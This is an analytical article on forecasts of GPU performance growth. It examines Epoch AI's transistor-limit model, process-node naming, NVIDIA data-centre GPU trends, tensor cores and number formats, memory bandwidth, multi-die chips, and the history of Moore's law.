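The regression can't distinguish between a fifth and four fifths. It also can't show what would have happened if transistors had stopped shrinking in 2015 and designers had kept adding cores, because the data include no such case. Epoch AI warns that the features are correlated, that the estimates may not be the true coefficients, and that nobody should interpret the regression causally.

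Epoch AI also makes a slip in how it deals with die area. Its model has no separate term for die area, on the grounds that core counts already reflect it, because cores doubled every 2.70 years while the square of the process size halved only every 3.23 years. But the process size halved every 4.76 years, so its square halved every 2.38 years, faster than core counts doubled. If process sizes were real lengths, shrinking alone would have added more transistors than GPUs actually gained, even before counting the larger dies. On the rough figures above, real density doubled about every 3.7 years. Process sizes therefore overstate how much transistors shrank, which matters for any forecast that extends them to a physical limit.

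### Where the trends stop

To forecast the leading GPUs rather than average ones, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used quantile regression, which can fit a line near the edge of a cloud of points instead of through the middle. For process size they used the 5th percentile, since smaller is better. For the number of cores they fitted lines at the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles. The four lines had different slopes, and they had no good reason to prefer one, so they chose one at random for each simulated path.

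They then added two limits, each as a probability distribution:

- The smallest process size has a median of 1.5 nm. About 97 percent of the distribution is below 3 nm, and almost none of it is below 0.7 nm, which they treat as a hard bound.
- The smallest workable number of transistors per core has a median of about 1.35 million. GPUs in the dataset ranged from 600,000 to 40 million, and those used for large machine-learning experiments from 2.6 million to 12 million.

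A simulation sampled trends and limits 1,000 times, and every resulting path of GPU performance has two kinks. The first comes when transistors reach their minimum size, after which a GPU can gain cores only by using fewer transistors per core. The second comes when the number of transistors per core can't fall any further, and performance stops growing. The median dates for the two kinks are about 2030 and 2033.

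The dates are sensitive to the assumed size limit. On the average trend, lowering the limit from 3 nm to 0.7 nm delays the first kink by ten years, and both values appear in the literature.

The final speed depends less on miniaturization than the model's purpose suggests. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 4.7 million per core. At 1.35 million per core, the same transistors would make 59,000 cores, and the formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without any further shrinking. The lower part of the predicted range therefore depends on how few transistors a core can have. Epoch AI bases that minimum mainly on past products, and acknowledges that chip architects might go below it once they can no longer rely on smaller transistors.

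Epoch AI also ran the model for the median GPU. The kinks came later, in 2034 and 2039, and the final speed was higher, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵, even though the physical limits are the same and the median GPU is slower than the leading one. This is because median GPUs doubled in speed every 2.34 years and leading ones every 2.69. Epoch AI trusts the forecast for leading GPUs more, reasoning that these have already become harder to improve while the median catches up. That seems sensible, but the predicted ceiling depends on which GPUs the model is fitted to, so it doesn't follow from physics alone.

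Epoch AI's forecast wrongly converts the final speeds to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming three years of use. The conversion leaves out the price of the GPU, since 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years is about 10²² FLOP in total. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the range would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

### Chips released since the forecast

Several chips are already in the range where the model has growth ending. Epoch AI's table lists these FP32 speeds:

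| Chip | Release | FP32 speed, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | August 2022 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| NVIDIA H100 (server version) | September 2022 | 6.7 × 10¹³ |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 8 × 10¹³ |

AMD is NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, and Biren is a Chinese chip designer. Their chips don't refute the forecast, because it predicts where growth will end, not when the first chip will reach that level. If leading GPUs kept doubling every 2.69 years from the MI325X's level, they would pass 10¹⁵ in about 2032. The forecast would be wrong if GPUs went well beyond 10¹⁵ without a new kind of transistor, or kept improving steadily after 2035.

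The formula still underestimates the MI325X. With the 19,456 cores AMD lists and a process size of 5 nm, it gives 5.4 × 10¹³, a third of the published speed. The MI325X is faster than the H200 mainly because each of its cores can do four FP32 operations per tick instead of two, a design decision for which the model has no variable. AMD builds the processor from eight small compute dies in one package, but these supply only 15 percent more cores than the H200 has, and the clock is 6 percent faster. At two operations per tick, the MI325X would reach 8.2 × 10¹³ and fall just short of the predicted range.

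Biren's figure probably has a similar explanation. The BR100's speed doubles from FP32 to TF32, a shortened 32-bit format for tensor cores, and doubles again at 16 bits. The H100's speed increases more than sevenfold from FP32 to TF32. The BR100's regular doubling suggests that even its FP32 figure is the speed of its matrix circuits, which the model does not include.

NVIDIA's own chips, by contrast, fell short of the forecast. FP32 speed rose by about 20 percent in the three years between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, even though Blackwell Ultra has two large dies instead of one. On the forecast trend, it would have more than doubled. Over the same period, 16-bit tensor speed grew by a factor of two and a half. The slow FP32 growth clearly wasn't caused by a limit on transistors, since NVIDIA was still adding them. It used them for tensor operations, which the model doesn't measure.

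Packages with several dies still pose a problem for the ceiling, even if they don't explain the MI325X. Epoch AI argues that larger dies would barely change the ceiling, because by Pollack's rule a tenfold increase in area raises performance only by √10, or about 3 times. But Pollack's rule applies when designers make a single core more complex. Copying a core ten times gives about ten times the peak speed, and Epoch AI's own formula gives a factor of 8.3. A "GPU" is whatever a maker sells as one unit, whether it has two dies or eight, so a maker could exceed any physical limit on its FLOP/s by adding another die. A limit per square millimetre, per joule or per dollar would be more robust, and Epoch AI does say that price-performance is what ultimately matters.

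### How small a transistor can get

The 0.7 nm bound is close to the width of an atom, while other estimates of the smallest transistor are many times larger. The estimates differ mostly because they refer to different parts of the transistor. Current flows along a channel, and a gate, separated from the channel by a thin layer of insulation, switches the current on and off. The gate length is the distance the current travels under the gate. In a FinFET, the width of the fin also matters.

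The table combines Epoch AI's survey of the literature with two estimates of what manufacturers could use in practice. One is from *More Moore* (2020), a chapter of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineers' association IEEE publishes and the industry uses to coordinate its plans. The other is from the trade site SemiWiki.

| What is measured | Minimum, nm | Reason for the limit | Source |
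|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length, any silicon device | about 0.5 | spacing of atoms in the crystal | Epoch AI |
| Fin width | 0.7 | laboratory fin about one molecular layer thick | Epoch AI |
| Insulation under the gate | 1.3 | 0.7 for an ideal layer, 0.6 for roughness | Epoch AI |
| Gate length, conventional silicon | 3 | state of the art as judged in 2010 | Epoch AI |
| Gate length, channel less than 1 nm thick | about 5 | leakage | SemiWiki |
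| Channel length, industry roadmap | about 12 | the gate loses control of the channel | IEEE |
| Gate length, flat channel with one gate | about 30 | leakage | SemiWiki |

Only the first row is strictly a physical ceiling, because a part made of silicon can't be smaller than the atoms in it. The limits of 5, 12 and 30 nm depend on technology, since a thinner channel lets the gate keep control over a shorter distance. Manufacturers got past 30 nm by switching to FinFETs, and could get past 12 nm with new channel materials if they learn to mass-produce them.

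The 0.7 nm fin, a 2020 prototype made of molybdenum disulfide, shows that one dimension of a transistor can get that small. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the area each takes up, which includes the gate's length, the metal contact and the insulating spacers between them. IEEE expected the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, to stop shrinking at 38 nm. The channel takes up 12 nm of that and the contact about 14. SemiWiki puts today's gate pitch at about 50 nm and estimates that channels less than a nanometre thick, close to the atomic limit, could bring it down only to about 30.

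### Process names and real distances

For process size, the model uses the name of the process node, which Epoch AI itself says "seems to be a made-up term", rather than any of these dimensions. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept it because in their data it closely followed the transistor's smallest dimension, and because they had few data on FinFETs. The choice is defensible for describing the past, but it becomes a problem when the numbers in the node names keep shrinking after the dimensions have stopped.

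Tom's Hardware reports that imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the leading chipmakers, expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030 at a node named A10, for 10 ångströms or 1 nm, but the node names on imec's roadmap continue down to 0.3 nm in 2038. An IRDS lithography paper summarised by Semiconductor Engineering has a "0.7nm node" in 2034, at the model's hard bound. Another roadmap, described by Wccftech, goes below 0.2 nm in 2046, which is less than half the width of a silicon atom.

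TSMC plans to introduce A14, a nominally 1.4 nm process, in 2028 (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025), which may be an early test of the model's median limit of 1.5 nm. However, "1.4 nm" is a name, not a physical length. The roadmap that Wccftech describes lists the spacing of the finest wires as 24 to 26 nm now and 20 to 22 nm at A14.

If the gate pitch falls from 50 to 38 nm and the wire spacing from 25 to 21 nm, the area per transistor shrinks by a factor of about 1.6. It would shrink by a factor of seven if the labels "4 nm" and "1.5 nm" were actual lengths. Designers can gain more density by rearranging the standard circuit blocks to make them smaller, without making the wires any finer. Still, the model probably overstates how much conventional shrinking is left, and for chip designers' practical purposes its first kink could arrive earlier than it predicts.

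### A date that moved

IEEE's 2020 roadmap forecast that "ground rule scaling", the reduction of the minimum distances that designers have to respect, would level off around 2028, with no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031. These dates appear to support Epoch AI's median of 2030, but they are not fully independent evidence, since Epoch AI cites the roadmap's 2022 edition, which still gave 2028.

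The roadmap's date has also slipped. IEEE (2016) put the levelling-off around 2024, so in both 2016 and 2020 the end was eight years away. It credited EUV lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, with controlling costs and so delaying the end. A sceptic could see this as part of a familiar pattern in which the predicted end of Moore's law keeps being postponed. A 1999 industry roadmap listed "no known solutions" to some of the problems of the next few years, yet transistor density rose about 300-fold over the following two decades.

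But the expected end point changed along with the date. Global Sources' *Roadmap says CMOS ends 2024* reports that the earlier roadmap had the gate pitch levelling off at 24 nm, with a channel length of about 12 nm. By 2020 the forecast channel length was the same, but the forecast gate pitch had grown to 38 nm. The industry had given itself four more years to reach a less ambitious target. Later forecasts pushed the end date back more slowly. IEEE's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) reused the basic tables from 2022 and kept the projected switch from shrinking transistors to stacking them, and imec now expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030. Imec and IEEE don't measure quite the same thing, but the expected end moved back by about six years between 2016 and 2026. It is therefore closer now than it was in 2016.

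### Building upwards

Once transistors can't get any closer together, manufacturers can stack them. Epoch AI leaves this out of its model. CMOS circuits use two complementary kinds of transistor, which now sit side by side. IEEE expected manufacturers to stack these in pairs from 2028, and to stack whole layers of circuitry after 2031. TSMC has already made an inverter, the simplest logic gate, from such a stacked pair at a gate pitch of 48 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest.

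A 2021 analysis by Veedrac, an online writer on hardware, examines how much further transistor density could rise. Epoch AI summarises it as a likely further gain of 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. The 20-fold gain needs no stacking, since the roadmap's dimensions for 2028 imply about a billion transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 50 million in 2020 GPUs.

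The factor of 100 comes from comparing two kinds of stack. A pile of 100 conventional layers, each 40 micrometres thick, has about 2 billion silicon atoms per transistor, because most of each layer is support. A transistor at the 2028 density covers a square about 120 atoms wide. If engineers could fit it into a cube of that width, and allowed ten times the volume for wires and power, it would need only about 20 million atoms. This gain would be in addition to the gain from stacking 100 layers. Veedrac stated that nobody knows which technology would achieve this, and pointed to biology as evidence that very small switches are possible. The argument shows that physics leaves a lot of room, but not how fast the industry might use it.

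Chips released since then have covered part of the factor of 20. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, or about 200 million per square millimetre if each of its two dies fills the maximum of 858 square millimetres. Density has therefore quadrupled in about six years, doubling every three. Reaching the full factor of 20 requires another fivefold increase, which at this pace would take until about 2033.

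A count of atoms also leaves out the defects and heat that come with stacking. More layers mean more printing steps, any of which can ruin the chip. IEEE's lithography chapter estimates that the rate of defects per step would have to fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than it does now. Heat could also force stacked chips to run more slowly. IEEE's 2020 roadmap gives a processor a nominal clock speed of 2.9 GHz in 2034, but an average of 0.8 GHz if the power per unit of area has to stay constant. At about a quarter of the clock speed, a stacked chip needs about four times as many transistors to match a flat one.

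## What product data show about process gains and design choices

Forecasts based on the smallest possible transistor attribute faster GPUs mainly to finer manufacturing. Product records show more because they list each chip's speed in several number formats, along with its memory, price and power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles these records for 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. NVIDIA has over 90 percent of data-centre GPU sales, and the paper covers only its data-centre products so that gaming cards and seldom-used chips don't distort the trends.

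For each measure they fitted an exponential curve:

Y = α × exp(βt)

Here Y is the measure, t is the year, and α and β are fitted constants. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with slope β, and the doubling time is ln(2)/β. For example, a slope of 0.48 means growth of 62 percent a year and a doubling about every 1.4 years.

The group fitted two samples separately. One contains only the fastest GPU of each year, judged by its average peak speed at 16, 32 and 64 bits, and only if its launch price was known. The other contains all 102 GPUs.

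| Measure | Doubling time, fastest GPU of each year | Doubling time, all data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 1.32 years | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed (FP32) | about 1.5 years | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit speed (FP64) | about 2 years | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 2.66 years | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.68 years | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 3.39 years | 5.03 years |
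| Rated power | 8.45 years | about 15 years |

The FP64 range in the last column reflects the difference between GPUs with many 64-bit units and those with few. The fastest GPUs gained speed more quickly than GPUs overall, but their prices also rose more quickly, by 22.7 percent a year compared with 14.8 percent for all GPUs. Speed per dollar therefore improved slightly more slowly for the fastest GPUs.

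Transistor counts in the GPU data behind Epoch AI's two-feature regression doubled every 2.68 years. At that pace, extra transistors account for about half of the logarithmic growth in 16-bit speed. The other half must come from higher clock speeds or more arithmetic per transistor. This split is rough because the transistor and speed figures come from datasets that cover different GPUs.

### The 64-bit speed that fell

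Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, while their 16-bit speed rose two and a half times from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 Blackwell Ultra B300 has fewer than eight ordinary 64-bit cores in each cluster of cores, compared with 32 in a 2020 data-centre chip.

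A physical limit cannot explain this fall in 64-bit speed, because NVIDIA had already reached the higher speed with an earlier version of the same manufacturing technology. AMD's best GPU of 2025, the MI355X, is also 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 at 64 bits. The MI355X is only 12 percent faster at 16 bits, and the B300 is seven times as fast at 32 bits. AMD and NVIDIA evidently gave up speed at different precisions to reach similar 16-bit speeds.

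Del Sozzo and colleagues write that NVIDIA "presumably" reassigned the transistors to the shorter formats that AI uses. NVIDIA doesn't publish how it divides the area of its chips, so this is an inference, but other speeds are consistent with it. Epoch AI lists 8-bit integer arithmetic at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the B200 of 2024 and at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ on Blackwell Ultra (B300), a 28-fold drop in about a year. The B300's 4-bit floating-point speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, whereas halving the bits usually doubles the speed.

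The FP64 doubling time of about two years for the fastest GPUs does not reflect this decision. Del Sozzo and colleagues excluded the B300 from the trend because it has so few 64-bit units, so the series ends before the steepest part of the fall. A forecaster who had extended the trend in 2022 would have been wrong about 2025 for reasons unrelated to transistors.

Government decisions also affect the data. After the United States restricted exports in 2022, NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 for China. These were essentially the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips, and the H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic. The 2023 export rules banned both. NVIDIA's next export model, the H20, has a 16-bit speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half that of the A100 from 2020. These export models are all in the larger sample, where they lower the growth rate even though NVIDIA could easily have sold them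 as faster products.

### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

The first tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced with the V100 in 2017, multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, where an ordinary core does one of each. Each of the 32 numbers in the first two grids is used four times, so ordinary cores doing the same work one multiplication at a time would have to read 128 numbers. A single instruction also starts all 64 multiplications. The chip therefore uses less of its area and energy for handling instructions and moving data, and more for arithmetic.

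Comparing two speeds of the same chip isolates the gain from design, because the manufacturing process is the same for both. The V100 performs 1.6 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations a second and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations on its tensor cores, almost eight times as many. Halving the bits normally accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of nearly four for the tensor cores. Comparison with the previous year's P100 suggests a similar gain, since 32-bit speed rose by about half between the two chips while 16-bit speed rose more than sixfold.

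Epoch AI has averaged such speed-ups over many AI chips. The tensor-core format TF32 is about 6 times as fast as ordinary FP32, 16-bit tensor arithmetic 11 times and 8-bit integer arithmetic 13 times. Epoch AI credits these changes with about half of the improvement in performance since their introduction. It gives a factor of 59 for the H100 at 8 bits, but its own table gives 30. The higher figure probably assumes sparsity, which doubles the nominal speed.

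These ratios reflect more than the benefit of shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also credits hardware data compression and the removal of unneeded data buffers, and suggests that NVIDIA probably optimized the H100 for the shorter formats. A ratio can also rise because designers neglect the ordinary cores. 16-bit tensor arithmetic is 15 times as fast as ordinary FP32 on the H100 and 31 times as fast on Blackwell Ultra. Since the number length is the same on both chips, the doubling of the ratio must come from how NVIDIA used the extra silicon.

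The number of bits can be halved only until it reaches one. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different values, a 4-bit format 16, a 2-bit format four and a 1-bit format two. Only two halvings are left from 4 bits, and if each doubled the speed, together they would increase it as much as three years of growth at the 16-bit trend. Falling accuracy will probably end these gains sooner, because rounding a model's numbers to so few values loses information. Software can limit the damage, but it adds work and usually has to be adapted to the data and the task.

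### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPU performance for AI grows much faster than Moore's law. The version NVIDIA presented in 2024 shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with sparsity, on Blackwell in 2024.

Epoch AI's table lets us split the gain into factors. It lists ordinary FP32 speeds of 9.3 trillion operations per second for the P100 and 90 trillion for the Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system. The same Blackwell GPU reaches 2,500 trillion at 16-bit precision.

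| Change from the P100 to Blackwell | Factor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit speed per die | 4.8 |
| Two dies in one package instead of one | 2 |
| 16-bit speed relative to ordinary 32-bit speed, mainly tensor cores | 13.6 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

The factors multiply to about 1,050. Finer manufacturing contributed to the first and third, since denser chips have room for more units of both kinds, but the speeds alone aren't enough to calculate how much. The factor of eight from shorter numbers and sparsity came from design choices. The gain from sparsity also depends on the data, because NVIDIA's chips can skip work only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

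Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law mainly because it mixes number formats. It implies growth of 138 percent a year, while the highest 16-bit rate they found, with sparsity included, is 73 percent. They consider the mixture questionable for describing past growth, since a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and "certainly incorrect" for forecasting, since the number of bits can't keep falling. The objection about forecasting is hard to dispute, but the one about past growth is weaker, because a developer whose model works well at 4 bits gets the whole speed-up.

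Without shorter number formats and sparsity, the gain is about 132-fold, or 84 percent a year. That is still higher than the 69 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the fastest GPUs, partly because the series starts in 2016, just before tensor cores brought a large one-time gain.

The trends also mix number formats. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the FP16 series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier years. The FP32 series switches in 2020 to TF32, which has only 19 bits. Both switches reflect what buyers could use, but neither can happen again. The fitted rates average over several such jumps, and recent chips have improved more slowly. In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold, whereas doubling every 1.32 years would have raised it eightfold.

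Other researchers have published much lower growth rates, mostly because they grouped the data differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues found rates of 62 percent a year at 16 bits and 51 percent at 32 bits, and they cite Epoch AI's rates as 36 and 28 percent. Epoch AI includes chips from many makers and fits separate trends for ordinary and tensor arithmetic, so neither trend includes the jump in speed from ordinary to tensor units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because die space used for one kind of unit is unavailable to the other. Epoch AI's method suits a forecaster who expects no further invention like the tensor core, while a forecaster who uses the combined series assumes that such inventions will keep arriving at the old rate. The two estimates for FP32 speed per dollar are nearly the same, at 30 and 31 percent a year.

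### Why memory bandwidth lags

In both of Del Sozzo and colleagues' samples, 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose by 30 to 33 percent a year. Engineers call this widening gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall. In 2023, Epoch AI found the same pattern among chips used for machine learning, where ordinary FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth doubled about every 4 years.

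Part of the reason is geometric. Arithmetic units fill the area of a die, so doubling the density of transistors makes room for twice as many. Data from memory enters through connections that are mostly along the edges of the die and don't shrink as fast as transistors. Energy also limits bandwidth. At the 5,000 femtojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for ordinary memory, Rubin's 22 terabytes a second would take about 880 watts, roughly two fifths of the chip's power. HBM uses less energy because its connections are shorter.

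Tensor cores made the imbalance worse because they speed up arithmetic without speeding up data transfer from outside the chip. Shorter number formats leave it roughly unchanged, because an 8-bit number takes half as long to fetch as a 16-bit one and the chip can process it in half the time.

HBM gave memory a one-time gain comparable to the one tensor cores gave arithmetic. The first NVIDIA GPU to use it, the P100, had a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice that of the best GPU of the previous generation. Since then, HBM bandwidth has grown by 27 percent a year, compared with about 13 percent for the cheaper graphics memory it replaced. But HBM is expensive. Across all data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every nine years, while 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every two years.

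A chip's bandwidth therefore depends partly on how much its maker is willing to spend. Bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit speed between the H100 and Rubin, so Rubin needs only about 180 operations per byte to run at full speed, compared with 300 for the H100. NVIDIA narrowed the gap between speed and bandwidth by buying more and faster memory, which it can do only as long as the HBM makers can supply it.

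### From one die to several

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask, also called a reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer, then moves on to the next. The largest rectangle it can print is 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die already takes up 95 percent of that. NVIDIA could no longer add much area to a single die, so with Blackwell in 2024 it began to join two dies with a fast connection and sell them as one GPU. NVIDIA had already put two dies on one board with the K80 in 2014, but they communicated through a much slower switch.

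Defects are another reason to divide a chip into smaller dies. If defects are scattered at random, the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. With one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, 44 percent of H100-sized dies would be flawless, but only 20 percent of dies twice as large. A manufacturer that tests dies before joining them can discard only the bad ones. NVIDIA also includes spare cores. The H100's die has 18,432 ordinary cores, of which NVIDIA activates at most 16,896, so it can still sell many dies that have a few faulty cores.

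Blackwell Ultra counts two dies as one GPU, which has a large effect on the measured trend. Its 2.5-fold gain in 16-bit speed over the H100 comes to only 26 percent per die, or 8 percent a year. Rated power rose from 700 to 1,100 watts over the same period, so speed per watt improved by 60 percent. The per-die figure somewhat understates NVIDIA's progress, because the company used much of the new silicon for 4-bit arithmetic. Still, most of the 16-bit gain came from putting more silicon in each package.

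Each added die also costs money and gives off heat. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider multi-die GPUs and shorter number formats to be short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. They doubt that the growth rates they measured will continue.

### One chip, many speed-ups

The importance of memory and connections depends on what the chip is doing. Inference means running a finished model. In agentic inference, the model works through a task in many steps, often using other software, and refers back to a growing record of what it has done. The chip has to keep that record in memory in a processed form and read it again as the model writes. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, long agentic conversations fill up the HBM, so operators have to move part of the data to slower memory and back.

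The world's capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* in November 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and that the 90 percent range for the agentic figure is 4.2 to 5.1.

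The agentic figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, a model of how many requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) already stored in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and support for short number formats, as well as arithmetic speed. Both growth figures include growth from buying more chips, so neither measures technical progress alone. Both cover the same chips, so they differ only because they use different metrics. In mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell family supplied 73 percent of the agentic capacity but only 50 percent of the peak arithmetic capacity.

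For a single GPU the choice matters even more. The table compares Blackwell Ultra, in its various versions, with the H200 of 2024.

| Metric | Blackwell Ultra relative to H200 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit integer speed | 0.08 | Epoch AI |
| Peak ordinary 32-bit speed | 1.2 | Epoch AI |
| Peak 16-bit tensor speed | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Modelled agentic inference per GPU | 8 | Epoch AI |
| AI agents served per megawatt | up to 20 | NVIDIA |

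The last figure is NVIDIA's claim about its own product. The company obtained it with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one required response speed, on a system that links 72 GPUs. NVIDIA counts agents per unit of power, whereas Epoch AI counts requests per GPU, and NVIDIA's tasks are much shorter, with a mean of about 27,000 tokens. Both figures can therefore be correct, but neither shows how much better the newer chip is in general.

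An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, argues that the FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit because what counts as one operation differs between chip designs. American export rules partly correct for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gets the same rating. By this measure the B300 is 3.54 times as powerful as the H200, a larger gap than in the 16-bit comparison, because its 4-bit speed is unusually high. The rating leaves out memory, which accounts for much of the difference in agentic work.

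Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will fall from 4.6-fold toward 3.3-fold. The gain from each chip generation is also shrinking. In Epoch AI's model, Rubin has 2.2 times the agentic capacity of the GB300, the Blackwell Ultra system to which the factor of eight applies.

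### Peak speeds and launch prices

Nearly all these comparisons rest on peak speeds. NVIDIA calculates them from the boost clock, the highest clock speed, which a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. According to Epoch AI's 2023 review, chips reach 20 to 70 percent of peak speed in training and 5 to 20 percent in common supercomputing work. If peak speed doubles while the share achieved falls from 60 to 40 percent, useful speed rises by only a third.

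Epoch AI's index is also calculated from specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against real use with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 achieved about half the modelled throughput. If the older H200 comes closer to its modelled figure, the true gap between the two chips is smaller than eightfold.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by running real workloads. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that records the throughput of working systems and the power their accelerators actually draw. Measuring power matters because rated power is often only about two thirds of a chip's maximum. But such benchmarks cover recent hardware, and no single modern AI workload can run on every GPU back to 2007. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak figures for that reason, and because peak figures let them track arithmetic and memory separately.

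Prices are even less reliable. NVIDIA usually doesn't announce official prices for its top data-centre GPUs, and large buyers negotiate their own terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find usable prices for about a third of their GPUs and left these out of the per-dollar trends. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation.

Even an accurate launch price includes NVIDIA's profit. When buyers want more chips than the company can deliver, it can charge more for a chip that costs the same to make, and measured price-performance then grows more slowly than the technology improves. If AMD or another rival forced NVIDIA to accept a smaller margin, computing could become cheaper for AI developers without any change in the chips.

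## Whether Moore's law runs on time, experience or research effort

The growth rates fitted to GPU data have only one input, the date. The date stands in for whatever actually improves chips, so a forecast works only while that cause keeps advancing at its past rate. If the cause is general scientific progress, the trend will continue almost regardless of what chipmakers do. If manufacturers learn by making chips, the trend depends on how many they make, and if research drives it, the trend depends on research budgets.

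### Moore's argument from cost

Moore's 1965 forecast in Electronics was mainly about which circuits would be economical to build. He saw few technical obstacles. With the dimensions manufacturers were already using, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. Nothing fundamental prevented factories from making every circuit free of defects, but they had no incentive to try because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. He thought the harder question was when to build such large circuits, and his answer was to build them when they lowered the total cost of a system.

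Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold rise since 1959 in the number of components on the most complex chips. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant that designers left less of the chip's surface without working components.

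Moore thought the gains from cleverness were running out. A new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible, so better layouts could add at most another factor of four. The other two factors together gave a 640-fold increase over 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, a slowdown that extrapolating from past data would not have predicted.

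Moore was right about the new rate, but partly by luck. Mollick (2006) explains in a history of the law that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than he had projected.

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. The 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By the early 1980s engineers applied the law only to memory chips, leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve. A later popular version had computer performance doubling every 18 months. But transistor counts grew exponentially for decades under every version, and the revisions don't explain that growth.

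### A timetable for suppliers

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software, mostly from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years before the others has nobody to sell to, and one that is two years late may lose the business. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose successor is the IRDS, gave these companies common target dates. The roadmap's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) describes shared tables that kept the ITRS working groups synchronized.

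Chipmakers reached smaller feature sizes earlier than the industry's roadmap had planned. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1999 roadmap planned for memory chips to reach a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 130 nm in 2002. Manufacturers reached it in 2001, and the new roadmap moved the 100 nm target from 2005 to 2003. Publishing target dates helps suppliers coordinate, but it also encourages each company to try to beat them.

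The same roadmaps projected clock speeds. The table combines the 1999 figures, as reported by the trade site Design & Reuse (2001), with the 2001 figures, which Kahng (2002) reproduced in slides.

| Year | 1999 roadmap, GHz | 2001 roadmap, GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2002 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | not reported | 6.7 |

Processor makers were reaching 2.1 GHz in 2001, as planned, and the new roadmap raised its clock-speed figure for 2005 by a quarter. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years. Instead, clock speeds levelled off around 2004, and processors at the 45 nm node still ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

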